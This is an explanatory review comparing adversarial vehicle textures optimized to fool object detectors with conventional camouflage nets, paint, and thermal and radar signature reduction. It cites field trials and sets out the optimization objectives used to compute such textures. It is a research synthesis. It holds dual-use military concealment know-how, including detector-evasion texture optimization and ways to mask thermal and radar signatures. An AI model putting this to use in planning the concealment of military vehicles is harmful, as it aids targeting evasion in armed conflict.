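# Adversarial Vehicle Camouflage and Conventional Military Concealment: Does an Optimized Texture Hide More?

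## What does each kind of camouflage try to defeat?

Military camouflage uses materials and techniques to make troops, vehicles and installations harder to find, or harder to identify once found. For a vehicle, this conventional concealment can include paint, nets, cut branches, and covers or coatings that change the heat the vehicle gives off and its radar echo. Its designers do not have any particular neural network in mind.

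An adversarial texture, a more recent idea than conventional camouflage, is a surface pattern that a computer optimizes, usually in simulation, until a neural network fails to detect the vehicle or mislabels it. Both kinds of camouflage go on the outside of the vehicle, but they act at different points in the process by which an enemy finds it.

### From sensor to decision

A sensor records light, heat or radar echoes from the vehicle and its surroundings as an image. A person or a detector then searches the image. A detector is a neural network that marks objects with boxes, class labels and confidence scores. If the search finds something, the next step is to recognize it as a vehicle, a tank or a particular type of tank. Finally, somebody decides whether to look again, send a drone or open fire.

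People and detectors increasingly share the search. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, says detectors are often the first stage of a chain that alerts human operators or further software. Alexander Schwegmann, a camouflage researcher at the same institute, similarly says in Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* that software screens the mass of sensor data and people can check its output before a decision. A vehicle that the detector misses may therefore never reach a human analyst, but the miss makes no difference to an analyst who is already watching that area.

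Conventional concealment changes what reaches the sensor. The U.S. Army (2010), in a camouflage manual since replaced by a later edition, lists the features that give a target away, among them reflectance, shape, shadow, surface texture and movement, and treats them all as forms of contrast with the background. A net lowers that contrast and covers the outline, which leaves any observer, human or machine, with weaker evidence. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, expect camouflage to hurt detectors for much the same reasons, because it hides key visual cues and reduces contrast. In most of their test photographs, which were close-ups, the vehicle stayed plainly visible under its net or branches, and the hard part was telling one turreted, tracked vehicle from another. Camouflage that causes this confusion can still count as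 a success by the Army's standard, since the Army considers it often enough to prevent identification.

An adversarial texture acts later, by changing what the network computes from an image in which the vehicle is still present, perhaps in full view. Schwegmann's example is a tank that the software classes as a tree, although it looks nothing like one to a human eye. The pattern must reach the sensor more or less intact. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* that a purely digital manipulation can be too faint to notice, whereas a physical one must be strong enough for a camera to record after manufacture, in real light and from real angles. Because a net works by keeping surface detail from the sensor, while the texture needs its detail to get there, there is reason to doubt that the two effects simply add up.

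There is also evidence that people and neural networks make mistakes under different conditions. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) laid horizontal bars over photographs of 80 everyday objects and animals. The bars were black or took a colour from either the object or the surrounding scene. The 165 people in the final sample saw each picture for 150 milliseconds, then judged whether a second picture showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time without bars, 87.4% with black bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars. Most transformers (networks that relate distant parts of an image to one another) also did worst with scene colours, but classical convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, did worst with black. People's scores with black and scene-coloured bars differed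 by less than two percentage points, and nobody was searching for vehicles. Still, the results suggest that colours that blend in for a person may not blend in for every network.

### How a detector turns pixels into boxes

A colour photograph enters the detector as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The network passes them through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. During training, software compares the network's output with boxes that people have drawn on thousands of photographs, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Nobody programs in a definition of a tank, so the network learns to respond to whatever pixel patterns accompanied tanks in the training photographs, including some that don't reliably indicate a tank in other pictures.

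Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, describe how a detector produces its final detections. The network outputs a long list of candidate boxes, each with an objectness score, which rates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a score for every class. Multiplying the objectness score by a class score gives the confidence, so an objectness of 0.9 and a tank score of 0.8 give 0.72. The software discards candidates below a confidence threshold. It then removes duplicates, which it recognizes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Details vary, and recent versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, have dropped the separate objectness score.

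An adversarial texture only has to lower the candidate box's confidence below the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the texture lowers the confidence from 0.72 to 0.45, the software drops the box and the operator sees no detection.

One common explanation for why a change of pattern can have such a large effect is that small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose a network computes a score *z* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* from inputs *xᵢ* and weights *wᵢ*. Moving every input by a small amount *ε*, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises *z* by *ε* Σ |*wᵢ*|. An image has so many inputs that the total can be large even when each change is minor. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, give a toy case in which shifting each input by 0.5 raises the probability of a class from 12% to 82%. Seven inputs with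 weights of plus or minus 1 are enough to produce this change, because the score rises from −2 to 1.5 and the sigmoid function converts those scores to 12% and 82%. The same arithmetic can lower the score for "vehicle". Guesmi and colleagues list this as one of several proposed causes, along with limited training data, and report no consensus among researchers.

A random repaint also changes thousands of pixels, but their effects on the network's output mostly cancel, while optimization chooses changes that shift the output in the same direction. On a real vehicle the designer controls only the paint, and distance, shadow and viewing angle all interfere, so practical textures tend to be coarse and bold. Wei and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between fooling the network, escaping human notice and remaining effective under changing conditions.

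### Miss rate and average precision

Experiments on detectors mostly report one of two numbers, and for concealment they can point in different directions.

A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true object enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall, at one fixed confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) ranks all boxes by confidence and measures the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. mAP is the mean AP over classes. Some benchmarks also average over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower figures, so AP values from different papers may not be comparable.

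Take five vehicles and a bush that the detector mistakes for a vehicle. The scores are invented.

| Object | Confidence, ordinary paint | Confidence, adversarial texture |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Vehicle 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Vehicle 3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Vehicle 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Bush | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Vehicle 5 (half hidden) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| **Miss rate at threshold 0.5** | **20%** | **60%** |
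| **AP** | **0.97** | **0.97** |

AP is the mean of the precision values recorded at each real vehicle in the list. Those values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5/6 (one of the first six boxes is wrong), so the AP is 0.97. The texture has tripled the miss rate without changing AP, because the boxes are still in the same order. More generally, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) point out in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that every confidence could fall as low as 0.01 without changing AP, as long as the ranking stayed the same. They also construct two detectors that each have an AP of 0.5. One finds half the objects with no false alarms, and the other finds all of them but draws a near-duplicate box for each.

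The table also shows that a miss rate means little without its threshold, because the enemy chooses the threshold. If the enemy lowers it to 0.35, the detector finds vehicles 3 and 4 again, the miss rate returns to 20%, and the bush still raises no alarm. A real landscape has many more bushes, so a lower threshold would normally cause some false alarms.

AP can also mislead in the opposite direction. Cao and colleagues show images of pedestrians in which an adversarial patch drives mAP almost to zero, although no person goes completely undetected. The patch breaks one good box into several poor ones, or shrinks it to the upper body, and none overlaps the true outline enough to count. An ordinary miss rate has the same flaw because it uses the same overlap rule. Cao and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only when no box touches the person at all. They are concerned with cars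 that should brake for pedestrians, but the same reasoning applies to tanks, because a box around half a tank will still draw an analyst's attention to the spot.

For concealment, the most useful figure is the miss rate at a stated threshold, together with a check for fragments. Many papers give only AP. A fall in AP shows that a pattern disturbs the detector, but it cannot be converted into a probability of staying hidden. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection from the air, also reports the average confidence on real cars, on the grounds that confidence measures the attack's success directly.

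### Sensor bands

Armies search for vehicles at wavelengths outside visible light as well as in ordinary photographs. In each wavelength range, a vehicle has a separate signature, meaning whatever it reflects or emits that sets it apart from its background.

| Sensor band | Wavelength | What the sensor records |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.4–0.7 micrometres | Reflected light, including colour |
| Near infrared | roughly 0.7–1 micrometre | Reflected light just beyond red |
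| Mid-wave infrared | 3–5 micrometres | Thermal radiation, strongest from hot parts such as exhausts |
| Long-wave infrared | 8–12 micrometres | Thermal radiation from surfaces near air temperature |
| X-band radar | about 2.5–3.75 centimetres | The echo of radio waves that the radar itself sends out |

In the two thermal bands, brightness depends mainly on a surface's temperature and its emissivity, the fraction of ideal thermal radiation that it gives off. Paint colour matters little. The U.S. Army notes that a running vehicle is usually hotter than its surroundings, that sun-warmed metal stands out by day, and that the contrast changes greatly over 24 hours. Radar responds to metal, size and shape, and some types also respond to motion. According to the manual, radar can detect a moving vehicle from 20 kilometres away. Light foliage may hide a vehicle completely from the eye but be transparent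 to imaging radar. Very few materials protect across all bands, according to the manual.

For decades, conventional concealment has had to deal with sensors that work outside visible light. According to Schwegmann, most work on adversarial textures concerns visible light, so most of these textures have not had to deal with such sensors.

### What the designer knows about the detector

To make thousands of small changes work together, the designer needs to know which direction each one should go. The U.S. standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attack falls between the two, with partial knowledge. Guesmi and colleagues instead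 use "grey-box" for attacks that carry over from one model to another, which NIST discusses under black-box methods.

An army that paints its vehicles normally works in a black-box setting, and a restrictive one, because it cannot even submit test images to the enemy's detector unless it captures the equipment. It can optimize the texture against a surrogate detector, a network it does have, and hope that the result works on the real one. Transfer is the part of the effect that remains when the detector, vehicle or sensor changes. White-box results are still useful because they indicate the most that a texture might achieve, but they do not predict how it would perform against an unknown opponent.

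### Two questions

Schwegmann expects adversarial camouflage to supplement classical camouflage, not replace it. He also calls its effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world" and says they depend on geometry, sensor type and distance. Saab, which published his remarks, sells camouflage nets. Experiments can test both his expectation and his claim about fragility.

One is whether there is any added concealment. Let *C* stand for the conventional measures already on a vehicle and *T* for the adversarial texture. With the place, distance, sensor and threshold held constant,

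added concealment = *P*(detection | *C*) − *P*(detection | *C* + *T*).

Results on bare vehicles do not show whether an optimized texture improves concealment under a net. Suppose the texture alone cuts the chance of detecting a bare tank from 0.90 to 0.40, and a net alone cuts it to 0.30. Adding the texture under the net might remove most of the remaining 0.30, do nothing if the net covers the texture, or make detection more likely if bold shapes show through the gaps and raise the contrast. A test of the two together also needs a control pattern with the same colours and coverage but no optimization, because any fresh coat of paint may change a detector's output.

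The other question is how much of the effect transfers when the enemy uses a different detector from the surrogate, or looks in a band the pattern wasn't optimized for. A texture could pass the first test against the network used to optimize it and still be of very little use to a crew that can't know which network or sensor is overhead.

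## How do nets, paint and signature management hide a vehicle?

According to JED (2021), a trade journal on electronic warfare, most armoured vehicles, from personnel carriers to main battle tanks, lack stealth features and present strong visual, thermal and radar signatures to modern sensors. Crews and depots therefore add concealment afterwards. A measure that helps in one band can be useless or harmful in another.

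### Matching the colour of the background

A surface blends in when it reflects about the same share of light as its surroundings at every wavelength the sensor records. The human eye needs only a rough match because it reduces the visible spectrum to three signals, so two greens with quite different spectra can look identical. A near-infrared camera may still tell them apart. Living leaves absorb most red light but reflect around half of the near infrared just beyond it. Many ordinary green paints reflect less near infrared, so a vehicle painted with one looks dark to the camera against bright foliage. Military paints contain pigments that imitate the sudden rise in a leaf's reflectance from red to near infrared.

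A net can also fail to match foliage in the short-wave infrared, from about 1 to 2.5 micrometres, where water in leaves absorbs much of the light and dry fabric does not. Ho (2012), in *Imaging and reflectance spectroscopy for the evaluation of effective camouflage*, warned that sensors in this region can defeat conventional camouflage. Adding layers can change a net's spectrum, because the lower layer reflects some of the light that passes through the top one, as lower leaves do in a canopy. Mikkelsen and Selj (2020), in *Spectral reflectance and transmission properties of a multi-layered camouflage net*, compared the reflectance of such a net with that of birch leaves.

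Camouflage matches its background only in a particular place and season. *Measuring and Predicting Sensor Performance for Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery* reports that a yellow net was left out of the summer and autumn flights over one area because everything there was green and no suitable spot could be found. Armies cannot test fabrics in every landscape where they might fight, so *Evaluation of military camouflage using hyperspectral satellite data* (Dethye and Vandewal, 2025) proposes a quick preliminary check that takes the spectra of distant backgrounds from satellite images with many narrow wavelength bands.

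### Breaking up the outline

Przybył, Mazurczuk and colleagues point out in *Research on the Effectiveness of a Visual Protection of Military Objects* that a pattern that only matches the colours of the nearby background makes a vehicle harder to notice but leaves its silhouette whole. An observer who does notice the vehicle can easily recognize it, and the match fails when the vehicle moves in front of a different background. Disruptive paint, which the Polish researchers call "deforming", uses large patches in colours that contrast fairly strongly with one another. The borders between patches create false edges inside the vehicle's outline, and patches that happen to match the background hide parts of the true edge.

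Camouflage patches have to be large because the eye can resolve only about one arcminute, which is 29 centimetres at one kilometre. Smaller patches blur into a single average colour, and the vehicle's silhouette becomes visible again.

Przybył and colleagues tested a green, brown and black pattern on a full-size steel silhouette of a Humvee. They stood it at the edge of a forest, in good light and with at least three-quarters of its height visible, which is close to the worst position for concealment. Observers who did not know where it was started 1,500 metres away and moved closer in 100-metre steps, down to 500 metres. At each distance they had up to two minutes to record whether they detected or recognized anything. Over six tests with three observers each, they recognized the vehicle at between 500 and 800 metres, and at 661 metres on average.

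In a parallel test with projected photographs, nobody recognized the vehicle at a simulated distance of 1,000 metres, which is consistent with the field result. For detection alone, the two methods agreed in only 11 of 18 trials. Observers viewing the photographs had to mark the vehicle with a laser pointer, and some marked the wrong spot. Nobody could check this in the field, so some detections there may have been false alarms. The trial also had no unpainted silhouette for comparison, so it shows how close observers had to come to a painted vehicle but not how much of that distance was due to the paint.

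### Covering the vehicle

A net or a layer of branches blocks part of the view of a vehicle. From far enough away, a camera cannot resolve the gaps, so each pixel records a mixture of net and vehicle. If the net blocks 80% of the view and matches the background, a fifth of the vehicle's contrast with the background remains. Any pattern on the hull, including an adversarial texture, loses contrast in the same proportion.

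Nets also change a vehicle's visible shape. *Lightweight Camouflage Screen System*, from Army Study Guide, explains that they cast patterned shadows that break up the outline. Poles hold the fabric away from the hull, so an irregular mound hides its flat sides and corners. Fresh branches match living vegetation across the visible and near infrared until they dry out. According to the U.S. Army's 2010 camouflage manual, nets and paint are effective only as part of a plan that also uses terrain and natural materials.

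### Lowering the apparent temperature

A thermal camera measures incoming radiation and converts it to a temperature. According to *A visible-infrared compatible camouflage photonic crystal with enhanced emission in 5~8 μm* (2021), an object is "invisible" to the camera when this radiation temperature matches that of the background. The object itself can be hotter than the background.

The radiation of an ideal emitter rises with the fourth power of its temperature *T*, and an opaque surface gives off that amount multiplied by its emissivity *e*. The surface also reflects a fraction 1 − *e* of the radiation that reaches it from surroundings at temperature *T*ₛᵤᵣ. The camera cannot separate the two contributions, so it registers an apparent temperature *T*ₐₚₚ given by

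*T*ₐₚₚ⁴ = *e* *T*⁴ + (1 − *e*) *T*ₛᵤᵣ⁴,

with all temperatures in kelvin. Take a roof panel at 310 K (37 °C) that reflects a clear sky at an effective 260 K, against vegetation at 290 K. With an emissivity of 0.95, which is typical of ordinary paint, the panel appears to be at 308 K and stands out by 18 K. With an emissivity of 0.6 it appears to be at 293 K, although it is just as hot as before, and the contrast falls to 3 K.

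| Panel | Emissivity | What it reflects | Apparent temperature | Contrast with 290 K background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm roof, 310 K | 0.95 | Clear sky, 260 K | 308 K | +18 K |
| Warm roof, 310 K | 0.6 | Clear sky, 260 K | 293 K | +3 K |
| Warm side, 310 K | 0.6 | Trees, 290 K | 302 K | +12 K |
| Cold roof, 290 K | 0.6 | Clear sky, 260 K | 279 K | −11 K |

Low emissivity therefore works well only while the panel is warm and the surroundings it reflects are cold. On the side of the vehicle, where the panel reflects trees, most of the benefit disappears. Once the engine has cooled, the roof stands out as a cold patch. The review *Controlling thermal emission with metasurfaces and its applications* (2024) notes that traditional thermal camouflage can work only at specific background temperatures, which explains the interest in surfaces with adjustable emissivity. *Li4Ti5O12* (2019) demonstrates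 such a surface, made of a lithium compound on aluminium, that looks cold like copper in one electrical state and warm like paper or glass in the other.

The formula adds up radiation at all wavelengths, while a real camera records one band, and it treats emissivity as the same at every wavelength and angle. It also gives the surroundings a single temperature and ignores sunlight and the air between vehicle and camera. It holds the panel at 310 K, although a surface that radiates less also sheds less heat and may become hotter. The photonic crystal, a layered material whose structure controls which wavelengths it emits, avoids this last problem by emitting strongly between 5 and 8 micrometres. Air absorbs much of the radiation in that range, which lies between the two bands that thermal cameras normally use. On a heating plate, a sample blended into the background in both camera bands while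 the uncovered part of the plate stayed visible. Slight damage along one edge weakened the effect.

Matching the background's average temperature is also not enough. Jacobs (1995) stresses in *Experimental evaluation of thermal camouflage effectiveness* that detectability depends on how differences in temperature and emissivity are spread over the vehicle and the background. A uniform panel can stand out in a mottled landscape even if its average temperature is right.

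Soil and tree trunks warm and cool slowly, while a thin net's temperature responds to sun and air within minutes. A net that blends in at midnight may therefore be obvious after sunrise, and a single thermal contrast figure is of little use without the time of day. In *A field-based method for evaluating thermal properties of static and mobile camouflage*, Selj and Heinrich (2018) mount competing materials identically outdoors and take six thermal images an hour for at least ten days. They discard periods with unsuitable weather and average the contrast separately for night, day and the transitions between them.

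### Bubble wrap and conveyor belts

Photographs from Bosnia and Serbia showed T-55 tanks under nets and slabs of rubber conveyor belt from local gravel pits. The crews claimed that the rubber suppressed the tanks' heat signature. The U.S. Army tested that claim in a trial of very cheap materials, which Papa and Fahlsing (2004) described to a NATO symposium in *Camouflaging Vehicles Using Field Expedient Materials, Commercial Hardware Store Materials, Camouflage Nets*.

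The Army ran the test in June 2001 in wooded, mountainous country in the western United States, at night, in clear, dry weather of about 4 to 10 °C. Thermal cameras on a hilltop recorded a Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, an eight-wheeled LAV-25 and a Humvee from one kilometre or more away. The team filmed each vehicle bare, with improvised "field expedient" camouflage, and with a more thorough "depot level" treatment. The Bradley's depot treatment combined belt rubber, British solar covers and two types of U.S. net. The team hung rubber over the LAV-25's wheels, draped net over its hull and put an insulated wooden box over its engine's air intake. The Humvee got a double layer of aluminized bubble wrap under its net.

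In the long-wave images at one kilometre, the bare LAV-25 was easy to detect, and its hull and turret were distinguishable. The depot treatment hid part of the vehicle and made the hull and turret hard to pick out. But the exhaust on the right-hand side stayed visible, and Papa and Fahlsing conclude that it "defeats the attempt at thermal camouflage". The treated Humvee, the smallest of the vehicles, did better, although an observer could still find it through the camera's narrow field of view after a search that might take considerably longer. The rubber reduced the heat cues from tracks, tyres and wheel hubs, so the Balkan crews' claim was at least partly right.

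Papa and Fahlsing give images and judgements but no detection rates, and the trial did not test vehicles warming in the sun. They still argue persuasively that whoever installs the camouflage should have a thermal camera to check that no hot part shows, because nets do little until the hot spots are gone.

### Three nets in the laboratory

Measurements of net material help explain why an exhaust is so hard to hide. Karli, Ranete and colleagues (2024), in *A Multispectral Camouflage Net Evaluation Capability*, tested samples of three multispectral nets, meant to work in several sensor bands at once, at the Belgian Royal Military Academy. They measured reflectance from 0.35 to 2.5 micrometres, thermal transmission in the mid-wave and long-wave bands, and radar behaviour between 9 and 11 gigahertz in a chamber whose walls absorb stray echoes.

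Nets labeled "multispectral" can behave quite differently. These three let through between 11.7% and 21.8% of thermal radiation, and their reflectance differed most in the near and short-wave infrared. Simulated or real sunshine ("solar loading") warmed them all by about the same amount, 8 °C give or take a degree.

A rough calculation from those transmission figures shows that a net can hide a warm hull but fail to hide a small hot part. If the net is at 290 K, like the background, and reflects nothing, a 310 K hull would appear to be at about 295 K behind the most transparent sample and 293 K behind the least transparent, so either net removes most of the contrast. But radiation rises so steeply with temperature that a 500 K exhaust behind the least transparent net would appear to be at 341 K, more than 50 K above the background, even with 88% of its radiation blocked.

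Many nets reach soldiers without such figures. *Laboratory Studies of Infrared Radiation Transmission of Camouflage Net Materials* notes that the thermal quality of camouflage nets is often undefined, that suppliers can sell most of them without a licence, and that drones have increased demand.

Researchers are also testing complete systems in more than one band. *Performance evaluation of a multilayer camouflage system for ground vehicles* (January 2026) covers both the visible and the mid-wave infrared, because multispectral sensors place greater demands on camouflage. Performance in those bands does not establish how well a system works in the long-wave infrared or against radar. The switchable lithium surface, for instance, changed its apparent temperature more in the mid-wave band than in the long-wave band.

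### Weakening the radar echo

Concealment from radar has to reduce the echo that returns to the antenna. Metal plates and the corners between them produce the strongest echoes. When a radar wave hits a conductive net, it drives electric currents in the net, whose resistance turns part of their energy into heat. The currents also emit waves, which an uneven net surface scatters in many directions, so less returns to the radar. Whatever passes through the net reflects off the vehicle, and the net weakens it again on the way out.

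Manufacturers can put the conductor inside a net's threads or coat the threads with it. According to FAS's *LCSS*, the U.S. Army's older Lightweight Camouflage Screen System uses tiny stainless-steel fibres as the conductor, and a radar-transparent version omits them so that units can hide their own radars without blocking the signals. *SAR-ISAR Blending Using Compressed Sensing Methods* (Larsson and Jersblad, 2015) used a knitted polyester net with a conductive coating of about 200 ohms per square, the resistance across a square piece of any size.

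That value was chosen because it absorbs about as much radar power as a single thin sheet can. When a radar wave meets a flat, thin sheet of resistance *R* head-on, the fraction of power that gets through is (2*R* / (2*R* + 377))², where 377 ohms is the impedance of empty space. At 200 ohms, 26.5% gets through, 23.5% is reflected and 50% is absorbed. A much better conductor would reflect most of the wave, and a much worse one would let most of it pass. After two crossings, 7% of the power is left, a reduction of 11.5 decibels (dB). The scale is logarithmic, so a reduction of 3 dB halves the power and one of 10 dB leaves a tenth.

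Outdoor measurements of nets give similar results. Larsson and Jersblad (2011), in *Near-field SAR for signature and camouflage evaluation in realistic backgrounds*, mounted an X-band radar on a 5.4-metre rail on a truck. They moved the antennas through 80 positions and combined the echoes into one image, a technique called synthetic aperture radar (SAR). At about 100 metres, the image resolved details of 0.3 metres. The targets were three metal corner reflectors of known strength, measured first bare and then under a net that transmits either little radar energy or a lot. The table gives each reflector's radar cross-section, the standard measure of echo strength, and the change in decibels.

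| Reflector | No net | Low-transmission net | High-transmission net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 98 m² | 6.9 m² (−11.5 dB) | 49 m² (−3.0 dB) |
| Medium | 10 m² | 0.45 m² (−13.5 dB) | 4.6 m² (−3.4 dB) |
| Small | 2.5 m² | 0.19 m² (−11.1 dB) | 1.5 m² (−2.1 dB) |

Clutter, the unwanted echo from the ground, makes the changes uncertain by about 0.6 dB for the large reflector and up to 3.5 dB for the small one. If receiver noise were the only limit, a radar's detection range would fall with the fourth root of the echo, so the better net would roughly halve the range and the other would cut it by about 16%. But clutter usually limits detection of a vehicle on the ground more than noise does. Larsson and Jersblad also imaged a T-72 tank from three angles, but they report how much the nets reduced the echo only for the reflectors.

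The Belgian laboratory found that the orientation of a net can matter more than the choice of net. The average attenuation of the three samples differed by only 2.22 dB, but rotating a net varied its attenuation between 3.3 and 14.71 dB. If these values describe a single crossing, as transmission measurements normally do, a vehicle's echo would lose about twice as many decibels because the signal crosses the net twice. A crew draping a net over a turret has little control over its orientation, so a single catalogue value may be a poor guide to the attenuation they get.

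### Putting a measured net into a radar image

Larsson and Jersblad's 2015 method measures the vehicle on the ground and inserts its echo into a radar scene. Flying an imaging radar over the same vehicle with every net, from every angle, would be slow and expensive, and the aircraft could hardly repeat its path exactly.

They put a standard German test target on a turntable 163 metres from an X-band radar. The target, known as STANDCAM, is a dummy vehicle of metallized plastic with wheels on one side and tracks on the other. They measured it with and without the conductive net. Software then represented each set of echoes as a small number of bright points, by solving

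minimize ‖*z*‖₁ subject to ‖*Az* − *b*‖₂ ≤ *σ*.

Here *b* is the measured echo, *z* lists the strength of a reflecting point at each place in the image, *A* converts *z* into the echo those points would produce, and *σ* is the estimated noise. Minimizing the sum of the strengths favours a solution with few points, which removes most of the noise.

Next they represented the background as points too. They deleted the points in the vehicle's radar shadow and weakened those in the net's shadow, since a net lets some of the wave through. They then added the vehicle's points, computed the echo of the whole scene, added noise typical of a real radar and formed the image. Because they added the vehicle before forming the image, the result has no visible seams.

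The images show that the net weakens the vehicle's signature. It is less clear how much harder the vehicle becomes to find, because the 2015 background was synthetic, with very little clutter, and the method ignored waves that bounce between vehicle and ground. *Advances in SAR-ISAR blending* (Larsson and Jersblad, 2017) replaces the synthetic background with measured ones and suggests running detection algorithms on the blended images, which would show how much a reduction in decibels changes the chance of detection. Larsson and Jersblad both worked for Saab, Jersblad in its camouflage business, and the Swedish defence procurement agency funded the two earlier studies.

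### What conventional concealment cannot hide

A surface that suits one band can be wrong for another. A metallic surface has low thermal emissivity but reflects radar, and visible camouflage requires dull colours. Przybył, Michalski and Radek (2025), in *Contemporary Coatings for Military Vehicles in the Context of their Protection*, conclude that a single coating layer cannot control optical, thermal and radar signatures at once. They favour combining paint with mobile multispectral covers, which stay on the vehicle as it drives.

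Driving produces signs that no cover removes. A vehicle approaching an X-band radar at 36 kilometres an hour shifts the frequency of the echo by roughly 670 hertz, which separates it from the echo of the stationary ground. A net fixed to the hull may weaken the vehicle's echo, but the net moves with the vehicle, so the shift remains. Driving also heats the vehicle, and *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts and tracks among the thermal cues that can give away a camouflaged vehicle. Tracks left on the ground can lead an observer to a well-hidden vehicle. The U.S. wartime manual *Camouflage of Vehicles* (1944) treated preventing and concealing them as just as important as concealing the vehicle.

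Paint soon loses its factory properties in the field. According to Defense Media Network's *Camouflage Today*, dirt, mud and sand cover vehicles so quickly that a paint scheme alone gives only marginal protection, and wet surfaces glitter in the sun. Coatings also age. In *The Influence of Operational Exposure on Changes in Parameters of Effective Camouflage*, Michalski, Pisarek and colleagues (2023) artificially aged them to estimate their service life. A texture that depends on exact colours would have to withstand the same dirt, moisture and ageing.

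Static nets also take time to use. The U.S. Army's *Operator's and Unit Maintenance Manual for Ultralightweight Camouflage Net Systems* (2003) tells crews to let a vehicle cool before covering it, except in an emergency, and to keep the net away from hot exhausts. At least two people must lift the packed net, which gets heavier when it absorbs water. Wind above 46 miles an hour (74 kilometres an hour) can blow down a high net made of several joined screens. The Army's 2010 manual lists the time needed to put up, remove and re-erect camouflage among the limits on what a unit can do, and adds that the faster pace of operations leaves less time for this. During a move or a short halt, a crew may have only paint and fitted covers. The enemy's cameras would then have a clear view of a texture on the hull, but also of the vehicle's dust, hot exhaust and movement.

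## How is an adversarial texture computed for a 3D vehicle?

Designers test patterns in simulation because repainting a real vehicle thousands of times would be impractical. Software puts a trial pattern on a 3D model of the vehicle, renders the model in many scenes, runs a detector on the images and adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's score. The methods described here differ mainly in how they render the vehicle, and all of them were developed on civilian cars.

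### One round of the search

The vehicle model is a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles. Its texture is a flat image. A UV map, named after the image's coordinates *u* and *v*, links every point on the mesh to a point in that image. A renderer computes what a camera in a given position would see. For each pixel, it finds the nearest triangle, looks up the texture colour at that spot and adjusts the colour for the light.

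Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, short for Full-coverage Camouflage Attack, use a fairly simple version of the procedure. Most of them worked at the Defense Innovation Institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Their street scenes came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, which also recorded the camera's position for each picture. A second network marked the pixels that belonged to the car. The renderer drew the car from the same position with the trial texture on it, and software pasted the new car over the old one:

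*I*ₐ = *m* · *O* + (1 − *m*) · *I*.

Here *I* is the original picture, *O* is the newly drawn car, and *m* is a mask that equals 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. The YOLOv3 detector then processed the composite picture *I*ₐ.

The software then works backwards from the detector's score to the texture. Suppose one pixel has the brightness *s* Σ *bₖtₖ*, where the *tₖ* are the brightnesses of neighbouring texture points, *bₖ* is each point's share of the pixel and *s* is the light that falls there. If *s* is 0.6 and one point's share is 0.25, the pixel's brightness changes by 15% of any change at that point. If the detector's confidence rises by 0.2 per unit of pixel brightness, it rises by 0.03 per unit of brightness at that texture point, so the optimizer darkens the point slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. For each point, the software adds up the gradients over all the pixels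 in which the point appears. It then updates the whole texture at once and starts again with new pictures.

### The objective

A general form of what the optimizer minimizes, put together from several papers, is

minimize over *T*:  E[*L*(*F*(*I*(*T*, *c*)))] + *λ*ₛ *S*(*T*) + *λ*ₚ *P*(*T*).

- *T* is the texture, the only thing the optimizer may change.
- *c* is one set of viewing conditions: the camera's pitch (its angle above the vehicle), its azimuth (its direction around the vehicle), its distance and the lighting.
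- *I*(*T*, *c*) is the picture of the vehicle with that texture under those conditions.
- *F* is the detector and *L* is the detection loss, which is high when the detector finds the vehicle.
- E[ ] is the expected value, the average over conditions drawn at random.
- *S* penalizes abrupt changes of colour, *P* penalizes colours that a printer cannot produce, and the weights *λ*ₛ and *λ*ₚ set how much each penalty counts.

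Researchers define the detection loss differently. In *DTA* (Differentiable Transformation Attack), Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) use −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the detector's highest confidence for a car. This loss is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1, so pictures in which the detector is nearly certain count most. Wang and colleagues instead add the predicted box's overlap with the car, its objectness score and its score for "car".

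Averaging over conditions, known as expectation over transformation, makes a texture usable on a real object. Without it, the optimizer would produce a pattern that works from a single camera position. No computer can average over every possible view, so the software draws a few at random for each step. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used eight pictures per step for 20,000 steps, or 160,000 pictures in all.

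Lou and colleagues point out that an average can also hide bad views. Suppose texture A leaves the detector's confidence at 0.3 in all ten views of a vehicle, while texture B lowers it to 0.1 in eight views and leaves it at 0.9 in the other two. B has the better average, 0.26 against 0.30, but a drone that circles the vehicle will detect it in those two views. Lou and colleagues therefore sample difficult conditions more often, with a probability proportional to exp(*s*/*τ*), where *s* is now a running average of the loss under those conditions and *τ* sets how strongly the difficult ones dominate. If *s* equalled the current loss, this would amount to minimizing *τ* log(mean of exp(*L*/*τ*)). With *τ* = 1, the value they used, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.32, so the optimization would favor A.

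The smoothness penalty adds up squared differences between neighbouring points:

*S* = Σ [(*x*ᵢ,ⱼ − *x*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (*x*ᵢ,ⱼ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²],

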